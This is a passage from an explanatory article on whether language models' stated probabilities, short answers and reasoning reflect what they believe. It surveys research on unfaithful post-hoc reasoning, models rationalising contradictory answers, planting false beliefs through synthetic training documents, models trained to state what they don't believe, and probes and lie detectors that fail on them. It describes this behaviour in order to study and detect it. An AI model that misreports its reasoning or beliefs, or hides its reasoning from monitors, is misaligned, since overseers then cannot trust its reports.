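Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired a model's own earlier probability, averaged over five answers, with the decision that followed from it. They never showed the models the real outcomes, so the training did not reward accuracy. A model that badly overestimated the risk of dropping out would learn to act consistently on its overestimate.

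The training worked well on familiar kinds of decision. When the three best models also wrote out their calculations, they misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. For models trained to answer without reasoning, the improvement carried over almost completely to new domains, but less well to new ways of presenting the payoffs. When Yamin and colleagues left a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, out of the training, 16–43% of these models' decisions still contradicted their numbers. Some models trained to reason did worse on unfamiliar classes than before training.

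The probabilities themselves showed the opposite pattern. New descriptions of the payoffs barely changed them, but they moved two to three times as far from the original answers in new domains as in familiar ones, at least in models trained to answer without reasoning. A developer who tested only one of these changes could easily overestimate how well the training generalized.

Some decisions had no right answer because the prompt left out one or both costs. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85% to nearly 100%. A model that doesn't notice a missing cost will still produce a decision, and an observer who takes that forced answer as evidence of a belief will attribute to the model a preference it never had.

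If a model's separate answers agree before it has been trained to make them consistent, a common belief is a natural explanation. If a developer has taught the model to calculate a decision from its stated number, the agreement may only mean that the model has learned the calculation. The trained model is still an improvement for the user, since its number explains its advice.

### Open questions and the odds of catastrophe

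The most favorable results come from the strong models in Smolin and Wilder's study, on questions with two possible answers and evidence in the prompt. In the kidney task, all 16 prompts contained the same description of the patient, including details such as age, weight and blood pressure history. A model that worked out the risk from scratch each time would give consistent answers, because it would start from the same facts. Defenders of the constructed-answer view expect answers to agree when prompts bring up the same considerations, so they can accept this result without conceding that the model held a view of the patient before anyone asked.

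On an open question such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, the model has to supply the considerations itself, and it may think of different ones when asked for advice than when asked for a number. Pal and colleagues' Metaculus questions were closer to open questions, and their models' bets matched their forecasts poorly. But those models were much weaker than GPT-5.6 Terra, so it is unclear whether the mismatch came from the type of question or the age of the models. Giving current models the same questions, with the market price in both prompts, would help settle this.

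Researchers can't simply apply Smolin and Wilder's method to a single open question, either. It measures how well a model's answers distinguish between hundreds of cases, and a model that ranks 500 patients almost perfectly can still be far off on one of them. With only one question about catastrophe, there is nothing to rank. Researchers could create cases by changing the deadline, the kind of disaster or the safety measures in place, and then check whether the model recommends more precautions in the scenarios it rates as more dangerous.

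Researchers could also ask a model for advice on decisions that depend on whether a probability is above a known threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 15% in one of Opper's polls and 63% in the other. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 30%. If Claude consistently recommended the safeguard in separate conversations, its advice would fit the 63% better than the 15%. Asking for advice is more practical than offering bets, because nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. But a model might recommend the safeguard because caution sounds responsible, so researchers would need to vary the threshold and see whether the recommendation changed at a consistent point.

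Predicting a model's decisions perfectly wouldn't convince everyone that it has beliefs. Wilder says predictability isn't enough, because many systems are predictable without believing anything. He thinks the prediction has to work by treating the system as at least roughly rational, with beliefs that suit its information and purposes. Smolin and Wilder's equations meet that standard in a simple way, but both researchers accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

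A hospital's risk calculator might estimate a patient's chance of kidney disease from a formula and recommend a test above a fixed threshold. The skeptic might point out that this estimate predicts every recommendation, yet few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator does only one thing, whereas a strong language model applies much the same pattern of judgment to patients, werewolves and survey experiments, including in descriptions that the fitted equations had never covered. That breadth makes belief a more useful explanation for the model than for the calculator. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks a belief must be an internal state that causes both the number and the decision, because two separate processes that draw on the same evidence could produce the same answers.

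## Whether an answer without reasoning is closer to what the model thinks

People often tell a model to answer with just a number because they want its initial reaction. They think the model would revise that reaction into something more acceptable if it were allowed to explain its answer.

The claim that an answer without reasoning is closer to what the model thinks assumes that the model has a view before it writes any reasoning, that its short answer reports this view, and that reasoning would lead it away from it. Evidence for one of these assumptions can count against another. Suppose a juror decides that a defendant is guilty as soon as he sees her, then spends the trial collecting reasons. He had a view before he deliberated, but he would give the same verdict on the first day and the last, so we would learn nothing extra by asking him early.

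Research showing that models decide first and argue afterwards only partly supports the popular claim that an answer without reasoning is closer to what the model thinks. It suggests that the model has a view early on, but also that reasoning doesn't change it. Supporting the claim fully would require cases in which a model starts with one view and reasons its way to another that is less its own.

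### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion has been established. Such reasoning still appears before the answer in the text, so researchers can test for it by cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model answer. If further reasoning no longer changes the answer, the later steps were probably post-hoc.

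Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied this test to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models that reason at length. They stopped each model at various points in its reasoning, forced it to choose A, B, C or D, and compared the choice with its eventual answer. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from activity inside the network. Finally, they had another model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

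On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could. For example, when R1 was asked about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of R1's answer before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 replies, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%.

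Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found early answers in much smaller models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. To test whether the early state affects the answer, they pushed a model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing, and the answer changed in over half of the cases. Random pushes of the same size changed fewer answers. Some of the redirected models invented facts to support the new answer, while others stated the correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The same method rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

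The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column gives the chance that the probe, reading the network just before the reasoning began, would rank a question Qwen later answered "yes" above one it later answered "no". Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
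| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Judging sports sentences | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

The anachronism result seems to count against the popular claim. Before Qwen wrote any reasoning, its internal state predicted its reasoned answers almost perfectly. But Qwen scored nearly 12 points lower when it had to answer immediately, so at least one answer in ten was probably different. If the early state was a view, the reasoned answers matched it more often than the short ones did. The comparison is imperfect because the worked examples in the short-answer prompt omitted the reasoning, and some short replies may have been unusable.

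### Reasons for both answers

An early leaning isn't always a view about the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare, for example, the locations of two places or the release dates of two films. They asked each question in both directions, so that the correct answer was "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, and let the models reason before answering.

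Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, giving as its reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, the reason it gave was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

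Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as rationalised only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and its errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The table gives the share of the 4,834 pairs that met this standard.

| Model | Rationalised pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
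| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The rates are low for the better models, though the strict standard would miss mild cases. Different wordings may also have led the models to recall different facts. But in a typical model, 18% of the rationalised pairs used the same facts but different arguments, which faulty recall can't explain.

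In these cases the model seems to lean one way and then argue for it. But if it leans towards "no" on a whole class of questions about what is south of what, we can't infer from that what it thinks about the Ajay River. A forced yes-or-no answer could easily reflect the same bias without the argument. The base model's rate also suggests that training a model to please users isn't the only cause.

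Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the closest example here of a model talking itself into an answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised its reasoning limit from about 1,000 tokens to 64,000, its rate of rationalised pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. The share of questions on which it failed at least once to give a clear yes or no fell from 27% to 6.5%, and for some of the questions it no longer left open, it made up reasons for a yes or a no. Reasoning did make the model less candid here, but it did so by replacing admissions of uncertainty, which a forced answer doesn't allow at all.

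### When reasoning changes the answer

Models don't always decide so early. Boppana and colleagues also used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. There, answers forced at the start of the reasoning predicted the final ones about as poorly as guessing, and the predictions improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Even on the easier questions, R1's reconsiderations seem to have been mostly genuine, since they were about twice as frequent per step in replies where the probe was less confident.

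One of R1's easier questions was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. Then R1 noticed the version number and changed its answer. Forcing an early reply would have produced the Python 2 answer, but it would be strange to call that R1's real opinion, and the correction a retreat into something acceptable, when R1 had overlooked part of the question.

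Other experiments found similar uncertainty. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), gpt-oss-20b often favoured one or more other answers to a maths problem before settling on its final one, and the steps after that point seemed to have no effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents changed their preferred action six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through their reasoning. If one of these agents had answered immediately, it would have given a preference that it was likely to drop.

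How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model. Larger versions of R1 settled earlier than small ones on the same exam questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without reasoning match mostly where the model's initial belief is strong. The popular method of asking for an answer without reasoning therefore has little use, because a strong initial belief will usually appear in the reasoned answer too, and the model would readily give up a weak one.

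In Kauk's figures for AI catastrophe, more reasoning left the models' estimates about the same and raised the top of their range, so there is also no evidence here that reasoning leads models to more reassuring numbers.

### What a model can work out in one word

Forbidding written reasoning also takes away working space, because the model can't store an intermediate result as text and use it in the next step. If it must reply with one word, it has to do all the work inside the network before producing that word.

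In September 2026, Subramani tested how much two OpenAI models could do under this restriction, using 24 prompts and at least 20 attempts at each. Four of the prompts involved the same airport, which is named after an inventor. They asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and each identified the airport less directly than the one before. The table shows how often each model was right.

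| Description of the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Serves the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four prompts have the same answer. When Astra gets it right for Belgrade and wrong for Einstein's birthplace, it has most likely failed to complete the chain of steps in the second case. Its belief about the airport hasn't changed. A forecast can also require a chain, for instance from a strike threat to a delayed safety test to a missed opening date. A model that can't complete the chain still has to produce a number, and a reader can't tell from the number that the chain is incomplete.

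The test was informal and used artificial puzzles, but the gap between the two models is large. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. This progress creates another problem for the popular claim, because a model that can work through several steps without writing them down could also consider how its answer will sound. Forbidding written reasoning in the strongest models may therefore hide this process instead of preventing it, as people had hoped it would.

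Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models with and without reasoning on three sets of ordinary multiple-choice exam questions. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. When the researchers hid the questions and showed only the answer options, every model still did much better than chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions.

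When GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered the hardest set without reasoning, they did almost as well without seeing the question as with it. They may have relied largely on clues in the answer options, such as an option that looked out of place. Seeing the question helped them considerably more when they could reason, so reasoning seems to have made their answers depend more on the question.

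Schoenegger and colleagues found that instructions on how to reason rarely made older models' forecasts more accurate, and two of the instructions made them worse. A short answer can therefore be at least as accurate as a long one, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the model believes it.

### Training affects short answers too

The training that teaches a model to hedge also affects the number it gives without an explanation, so diplomacy is not just something the model adds after forming an answer. If raters preferred moderate estimates on alarming subjects, training makes the model more likely to answer "10" than "60", with or without an explanation. Developers also train models on requests for short replies, so a model can learn which bare numbers people find acceptable.

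A short answer may also be a stock figure from the training text, as Kauk suspects of the usual 10% for AI catastrophe. A model may be especially likely to repeat such a figure when it has no space to consider the details of the question. A researcher could check for this by adding details that should change the estimate, such as a deadline of two years or a worldwide ban on training larger models. If the reasoned answers change and the short ones stay at 10%, the short ones are probably a stock figure.

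A better test would compare how well each kind of answer predicts what the model does. Yamin and colleagues' medical experiment comes closest to this. GPT-5's stated probabilities left out slightly more of the information in its decisions at minimal reasoning than at high reasoning. This small difference doesn't support the idea that stated probabilities are closer to what the model thinks when it reasons less.

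### Fast and slow thinking

The popular claim is appealing largely because of a comparison with people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and we sometimes trust the fast kind to be more honest. An interviewer might feel uneasy about a candidate because of the candidate's accent, then list respectable reasons for the rejection. The unease explains the decision better than the listed reasons do.

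But even people's first reactions often aren't what they believe. Suppose a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked when it covered half the lake, many people think of day 24 before they work out that the answer is day 47. Someone who blurted out "24" and then corrected herself would object if told that 24 was her true opinion. We take the interviewer's reaction more seriously because it affects how he behaves, and he will probably have it again with the next candidate. A model's quick answers would also need to recur and affect its behavior before anyone could treat them as revealing what it thinks.

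The comparison also misdescribes how models work. Kahneman's fast and slow thinking work differently from each other, and a person can notice an intuition and override it. A language model uses the same network to write a one-word answer and each token of a long argument, so its slow thinking is a series of fast steps, each of which can use the text from the earlier ones. A model that reasons first also hasn't given the short answer, so it has no first reply to override. Some early internal state might act like an intuition, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, but their anachronism results suggest that a short answer can be a poor report of that state.

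The closest human experience may be continuing to defend an answer because you have already given it. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open model answers a question about a car wash and lists sensible considerations. One of them is whether the car is already parked nearby, which is the point that matters, but the model doesn't use it. The reasoning was good enough to correct the answer, and forbidding it would only have hidden the evidence that something was wrong.

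### Five lines of reasoning about one patient

When a model reasons, its answer depends partly on which line of reasoning it happens to write. Smolin and Wilder measured how much in Gemma 3 12B and the stronger DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, they had the model write five separate openings that discussed how likely the outcome was but did not have to give a number. They then had the model continue each opening five times, giving a probability each time. This produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

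If the opening made no difference, two answers that shared an opening would be no more alike than two that didn't. Let $\sigma_o^2$ be the variance between openings for the same case, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between answers that share an opening. The share of the variation that depends on the opening is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

It was typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which opening it had written. The rest came from later reasoning and the final draw.

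This matters to anyone who tries to find a model's belief by averaging. Suppose answers to one question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, split equally between the two sources. The average of $m$ openings with $k$ answers each has a variance of

$$\frac{50}{m} + \frac{50}{mk}$$

The average of five answers from one opening has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, compared with 4.5 points for the average of one answer from each of five openings. Averaging 100 answers from a single opening would only lower the standard deviation from 7.7 to about 7.1 points.

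Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the effect extended to decisions. They wrote 20 openings per case and gave the model all 16 questions after each one. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same opening. The opening therefore changed the model's later behaviour as well as its stated number, as a change of belief would. But probabilities from a different opening still predicted the decisions to some extent, so the lines of reasoning had something in common.

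### Whose belief is it?

These results make "what the model thinks" ambiguous. Smolin and Wilder describe three possible holders of the belief from the philosophical literature, where David Chalmers and, separately, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin have discussed the problem. The belief could belong to the trained model, which is the same in every conversation; to an instance, which is the model together with the text it is given; or to a persona, which is a character the model adopts in many conversations but not all.

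Suppose five instances of a model read the same patient's notes, reason separately, and put the risk of kidney disease at 12%, 15%, 18%, 25% and 30%. Each might then recommend tests that fit its own estimate. We could say that the five instances have five different beliefs, as five doctors might, and that the trained model's belief is something more general, such as a tendency to put patients like this one at about 20%. Neither description is wrong, but an instance's own estimate is better for predicting the rest of its conversation, while the average is better for predicting a new one.

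Researchers could test personas in the same way, by asking about the same patient under system prompts that cast the model as a cautious doctor, a cost-conscious manager or a plain assistant. They could then measure how much of the variation in answers depends on the character. If answers agreed closely within each character and differed widely between characters, it would be more useful to attribute beliefs to personas than to the trained model. A number that the plain assistant gave without explanation would then still be that character's estimate.

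The distinction between model and instance also allows a better defence of short answers. Before any reasoning, every instance given the same prompt works from the same text. Their reasoning can then differ, so a short answer might be closer to the trained model's general tendency than one reasoned answer is. Smolin and Wilder can't confirm this, because all their prompts for numbers and decisions asked for reasoning first.

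Even if it is true, averaging reasoned answers from many fresh conversations would also cancel out chance variation between chains of reasoning, while keeping the reasoning the question needs. If that average is 22% and the short answers cluster at 30%, the 30% may well be the model's usual first response to the wording. We would need some evidence that it affects anything else the model does before calling it the model's real view.

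## What internal states add to the written answer

The model gave 30% for the tram line when it answered quickly and 22% after reasoning, and more text may not settle which is its view. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also read its token probabilities and examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes a text.

### Reading confidence from the next token

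A one-word answer doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that replies "Yes" may have given that token a probability of 55% or 99%, and researchers can find out by recording the probabilities just before it answers. They can do the same when the answer is a bare percentage. If a model gives "30" a probability of 50%, "25" a probability of 30% and "20" a probability of 20%, its average answer is 26.5%, which researchers can calculate from one run instead of sampling hundreds of replies.

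These probabilities are often lopsided, however. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to correct for models that favoured one answer whatever the question. They counted an answer as yes only if

$$s_{\text{yes}} > s_{\text{no}} + \gamma$$

where $s$ is the model's raw score for each answer and $\gamma$ is a margin that makes half of the answers come out as yes. Over five models, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. But Burns and colleagues could find the margin only because they had built question sets in which half of the correct answers were yes. Someone with a single question about a tram line can't do that.

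Whether token probabilities or stated probabilities are better calibrated seems to depend on the model and the format. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A year later, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that for chatbots trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities. But according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a 2025 review by Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters found that stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence researchers can recover from token probabilities, and more likely to be too high.

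These results all concern accuracy, so they can't show which number the model acts on. Token probabilities predicted actions better in Pal and colleagues' tests, but they were less coherent than written numbers in Li and colleagues' experiment with Qwen. Neither measure can be generally assumed to be the model's real confidence. If the two disagree about the tram line, that is a reason to treat the written 30% as imprecise.

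### When the first token and the finished reply disagree

Researchers often read only the first token of a reply, because it is cheap and gives a tidy number. The finished reply can say something else. Suppose a model asked about the tram line begins with "Yes" 30% of the time, "No" 20% of the time and "Well" 50% of the time. Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives 60% for yes. But if 80% of the replies that begin with "Well" go on to say no, the finished replies favour no. For each possible first token $t$,

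$$P(\text{reply says yes}) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{reply says yes} \mid t)$$

which here is $0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.20$, or 40%.

Chatbots are probably more prone to this than base models, because their later training teaches them to open with caveats. Numerical answers are also difficult to interpret because some models write them one digit at a time, so a high probability on "3" could mean the answer is 3%, 30% or 35%.

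Telling the model to reply with one word removes most of the mismatch, but only by ruling out the half of its replies that begin with "Well". The one-word answer could easily be yes even if the model would usually say no when allowed to finish.

### Looking for truth without labels

Boppana and colleagues used a probe, which takes only a model's activations as input, to predict the model's final answer. Researchers looking for beliefs usually train a probe on the activations from statements they have labelled true or false, then test whether it classifies new statements correctly.

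Burns and colleagues wanted to do this without labels, so that the method could still work where people don't know the answer or have trained the model to repeat their mistakes. They relied on logic instead, since the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
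2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". The aim is to remove the traces of the two words, so that truth is the main difference left.
4. Train a probe to turn each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, without telling it which answers are right.

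If the probe gives $p^+$ to the "Yes" version and $p^-$ to the "No" version, the training minimises the average of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two numbers sum to 1. That would include 0.5 and 0.5 for every question, so the other term rules this out by pushing the smaller number towards zero. For a new question, Burns and colleagues averaged $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and counted a result above 0.5 as one answer and below 0.5 as the other. The method doesn't identify which answer means "true", so they scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

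The probe got 71.2% of answers right on average, compared with 67.2% for the same five models' corrected outputs. A probe trained with labels got 83.7% right, so the activations contained much information that did not appear in the outputs.

Burns and colleagues also put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to test whether the model would imitate them. The bad examples had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The internal-state view predicts this result, which is also a reason to distrust a forced answer that follows misleading text.

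### A probe that had learned the word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes met the training objective almost perfectly but sorted true statements from false ones with only 50–57% accuracy, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

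Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. Those numbers sum to roughly 1 and are close to 0 or 1, so the objective could not penalise them. Subtracting the averages did not prevent this, though it should have.

A better subtraction might fix that failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that many properties besides truth follow the same logic. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also equals 1. A probe could therefore track what experts usually say about AI catastrophe and pass every test of coherence without showing whether the model agrees with them.

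The method also can't recover a degree of belief. If a probe assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to a pair, the penalty is 0.16, but if it assigns 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes every answer toward 0 or 1, regardless of the model's own confidence. At best, the result indicates which answer in the pair the model favors, so it can't be used to check a stated probability such as 30%.

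Later probes also worked on negated statements. The classifier in *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. But a probe that handles negation may still be detecting some property other than truth.

### Four standards applied to one probe

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), then propose four requirements for what a probe would have to find. An internal state can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to a probe from the pair's earlier experiments, which followed a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Herrmann and Levinstein trained the probe on labeled activations from LLaMA 30b's last layer and tested it on topics left out of its training.

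| Standard | What it requires | How the probe did |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | 72–97% right, depending on the topic |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, and stays the same under rewording | 83% right on scientific facts, but 41% on their negations |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | It worked on new topics, but reached only 53% on negated facts after training on other negations |
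| Use | The model relies on the state when it writes | Not tested |

An accuracy of 41% is worse than guessing. The probe must often have classified a statement and its negation the same way, so it was not detecting whether the model believed the whole sentence.

Accuracy is the easiest standard to test but the least useful for contested questions, because researchers can check it only on settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of statements unsuitable for such checks include the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence within a decade. They hope that a state that is uniform across the topics researchers can check will also be uniform across the others. The evidence for that is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern marking truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might track truth piecemeal, in which case there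 would be no single state to find.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behavior changes. In an illustration by Herrmann and Levinstein, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, the model should start recommending the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark made a simpler change of this kind and measured whether the model became less likely to label a true statement "True". That is weaker evidence, because a state could affect whether the model answers "True" without affecting its advice.

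### Familiar fictions and invented names

A belief should also stay the same when someone mentions something unrelated and made up. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 open models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They added statements about things that don't exist. Some came from fiction that was probably covered in the models' training data, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

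In the probe version, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one group of made-up statements labelled as true. If $B_0$ is the set of real truths that the original probe accepted and $B_1$ is the set that the new probe accepted, the retraction rate is

$$\rho = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B_1|}{|B_0|}$$

the share of accepted truths that the new probe rejected. In the prompt version, they showed the model 100 made-up statements from one group and asked whether a real truth was true, false or neither, counting only the letters of the three options. The table shows the median share of truths that models stopped calling true.

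| Made-up statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names with spelling like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names with spelling like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar material was much more disruptive than familiar fiction. With the probe, the rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

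The two versions changed different things, so their results don't show that the model's beliefs stay stable internally while its written answers change. In the probe version, only the labels changed. The model didn't read the made-up statements before the true ones, so its activations for the true ones stayed the same, and the low rates show only that retraining the probe barely moved the boundary between true and not true. A fair comparison would apply the original probe to activations recorded after the model had read the 100 statements.

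The prompt results are still a reason for caution about forced answers. Reading about the fictional Norminsk gives no reason to doubt where a real city is, though it may have led the models to treat the conversation as being about an imaginary world. The true statements they stopped treating as true were often obscure or ambiguous, such as "Lima is in the United States", which is true of Lima, Ohio. A contested forecast is at least as open to interpretation.

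### Facts that researchers planted

Measures of belief are hard to check because nobody knows independently what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by planting false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They planted 24 of these in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods. The first used a persuasive system prompt, the second edited the network's stored associations directly, and the third trained the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as established.

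Direct editing worked poorly. The prompted and the trained models both used the planted facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by warning them that their training had included something false and telling them to answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, but the trained models usually kept it unless it was wildly implausible. Longer reasoning hardly changed the answers of a second model, Qwen3 32B.

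Two models can both reply "450" when only one of them would maintain that answer if challenged. The forced answer alone can't distinguish them. An ordinary truth probe couldn't either, because for both methods it mostly classified the planted fact as true and the real one as false.

A stricter probe did better at separating planted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained the probe on every topic except the one they were testing. The probe identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when the probe identified a false fact, the model may not have disbelieved it. The probe seems to have relied partly on how ordinary a statement looked, and the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise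 than normal web text.

Sometimes there is no simple answer to whether a model believes a planted fact. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law in physics problems but marked it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. A yes-or-no question about gravity would have revealed only one of these dispositions.

For beliefs the models did adopt, though, the experiment supports the reported-belief view. The trained models' direct answers matched how they wrote code, made estimates and argued, even though the training documents looked nothing like those tasks. A model also learns ordinary facts from documents, so there is reason to expect that many of its answers about them also match what it does in other tasks.

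*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which a model states something it doesn't believe. Cooney trained 13 models to do this and verified their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to other tasks. He tried four lie detectors: two probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and another model that judged the written reasoning.

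In a test of 31 open models, all four lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. The probes and the token-probability classifier did sharply worse on the 13 models that had been trained to give answers that differed from their beliefs. The judge that read the models' reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Internal methods were therefore weakest where training had caused the mismatch between answer and belief, which is the situation people have in mind when they suspect that training has made a chatbot's estimates more diplomatic.

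Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the same character gave both the right and wrong answers. If a probe can track a character's beliefs, then evidence that a model believes its answer of 30% might apply only to the assistant character that users normally talk to.

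### Asking a model about its own states

A user who doubts a forced answer may ask, "Is that what you really think?" The reply is informative only if the model can report on its own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing those states. To make a pattern for "all caps", he recorded Claude's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on comparison text. He then added the pattern to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

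In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

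Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to change if the internal state changes, and not to be inferred from the model's own earlier text. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, as when a person notices that she is thinking about love instead of just blurting out "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for that last condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the condition that reports change with the state, because in its experiments they tracked changes to the hidden states while the visible text stayed the same.

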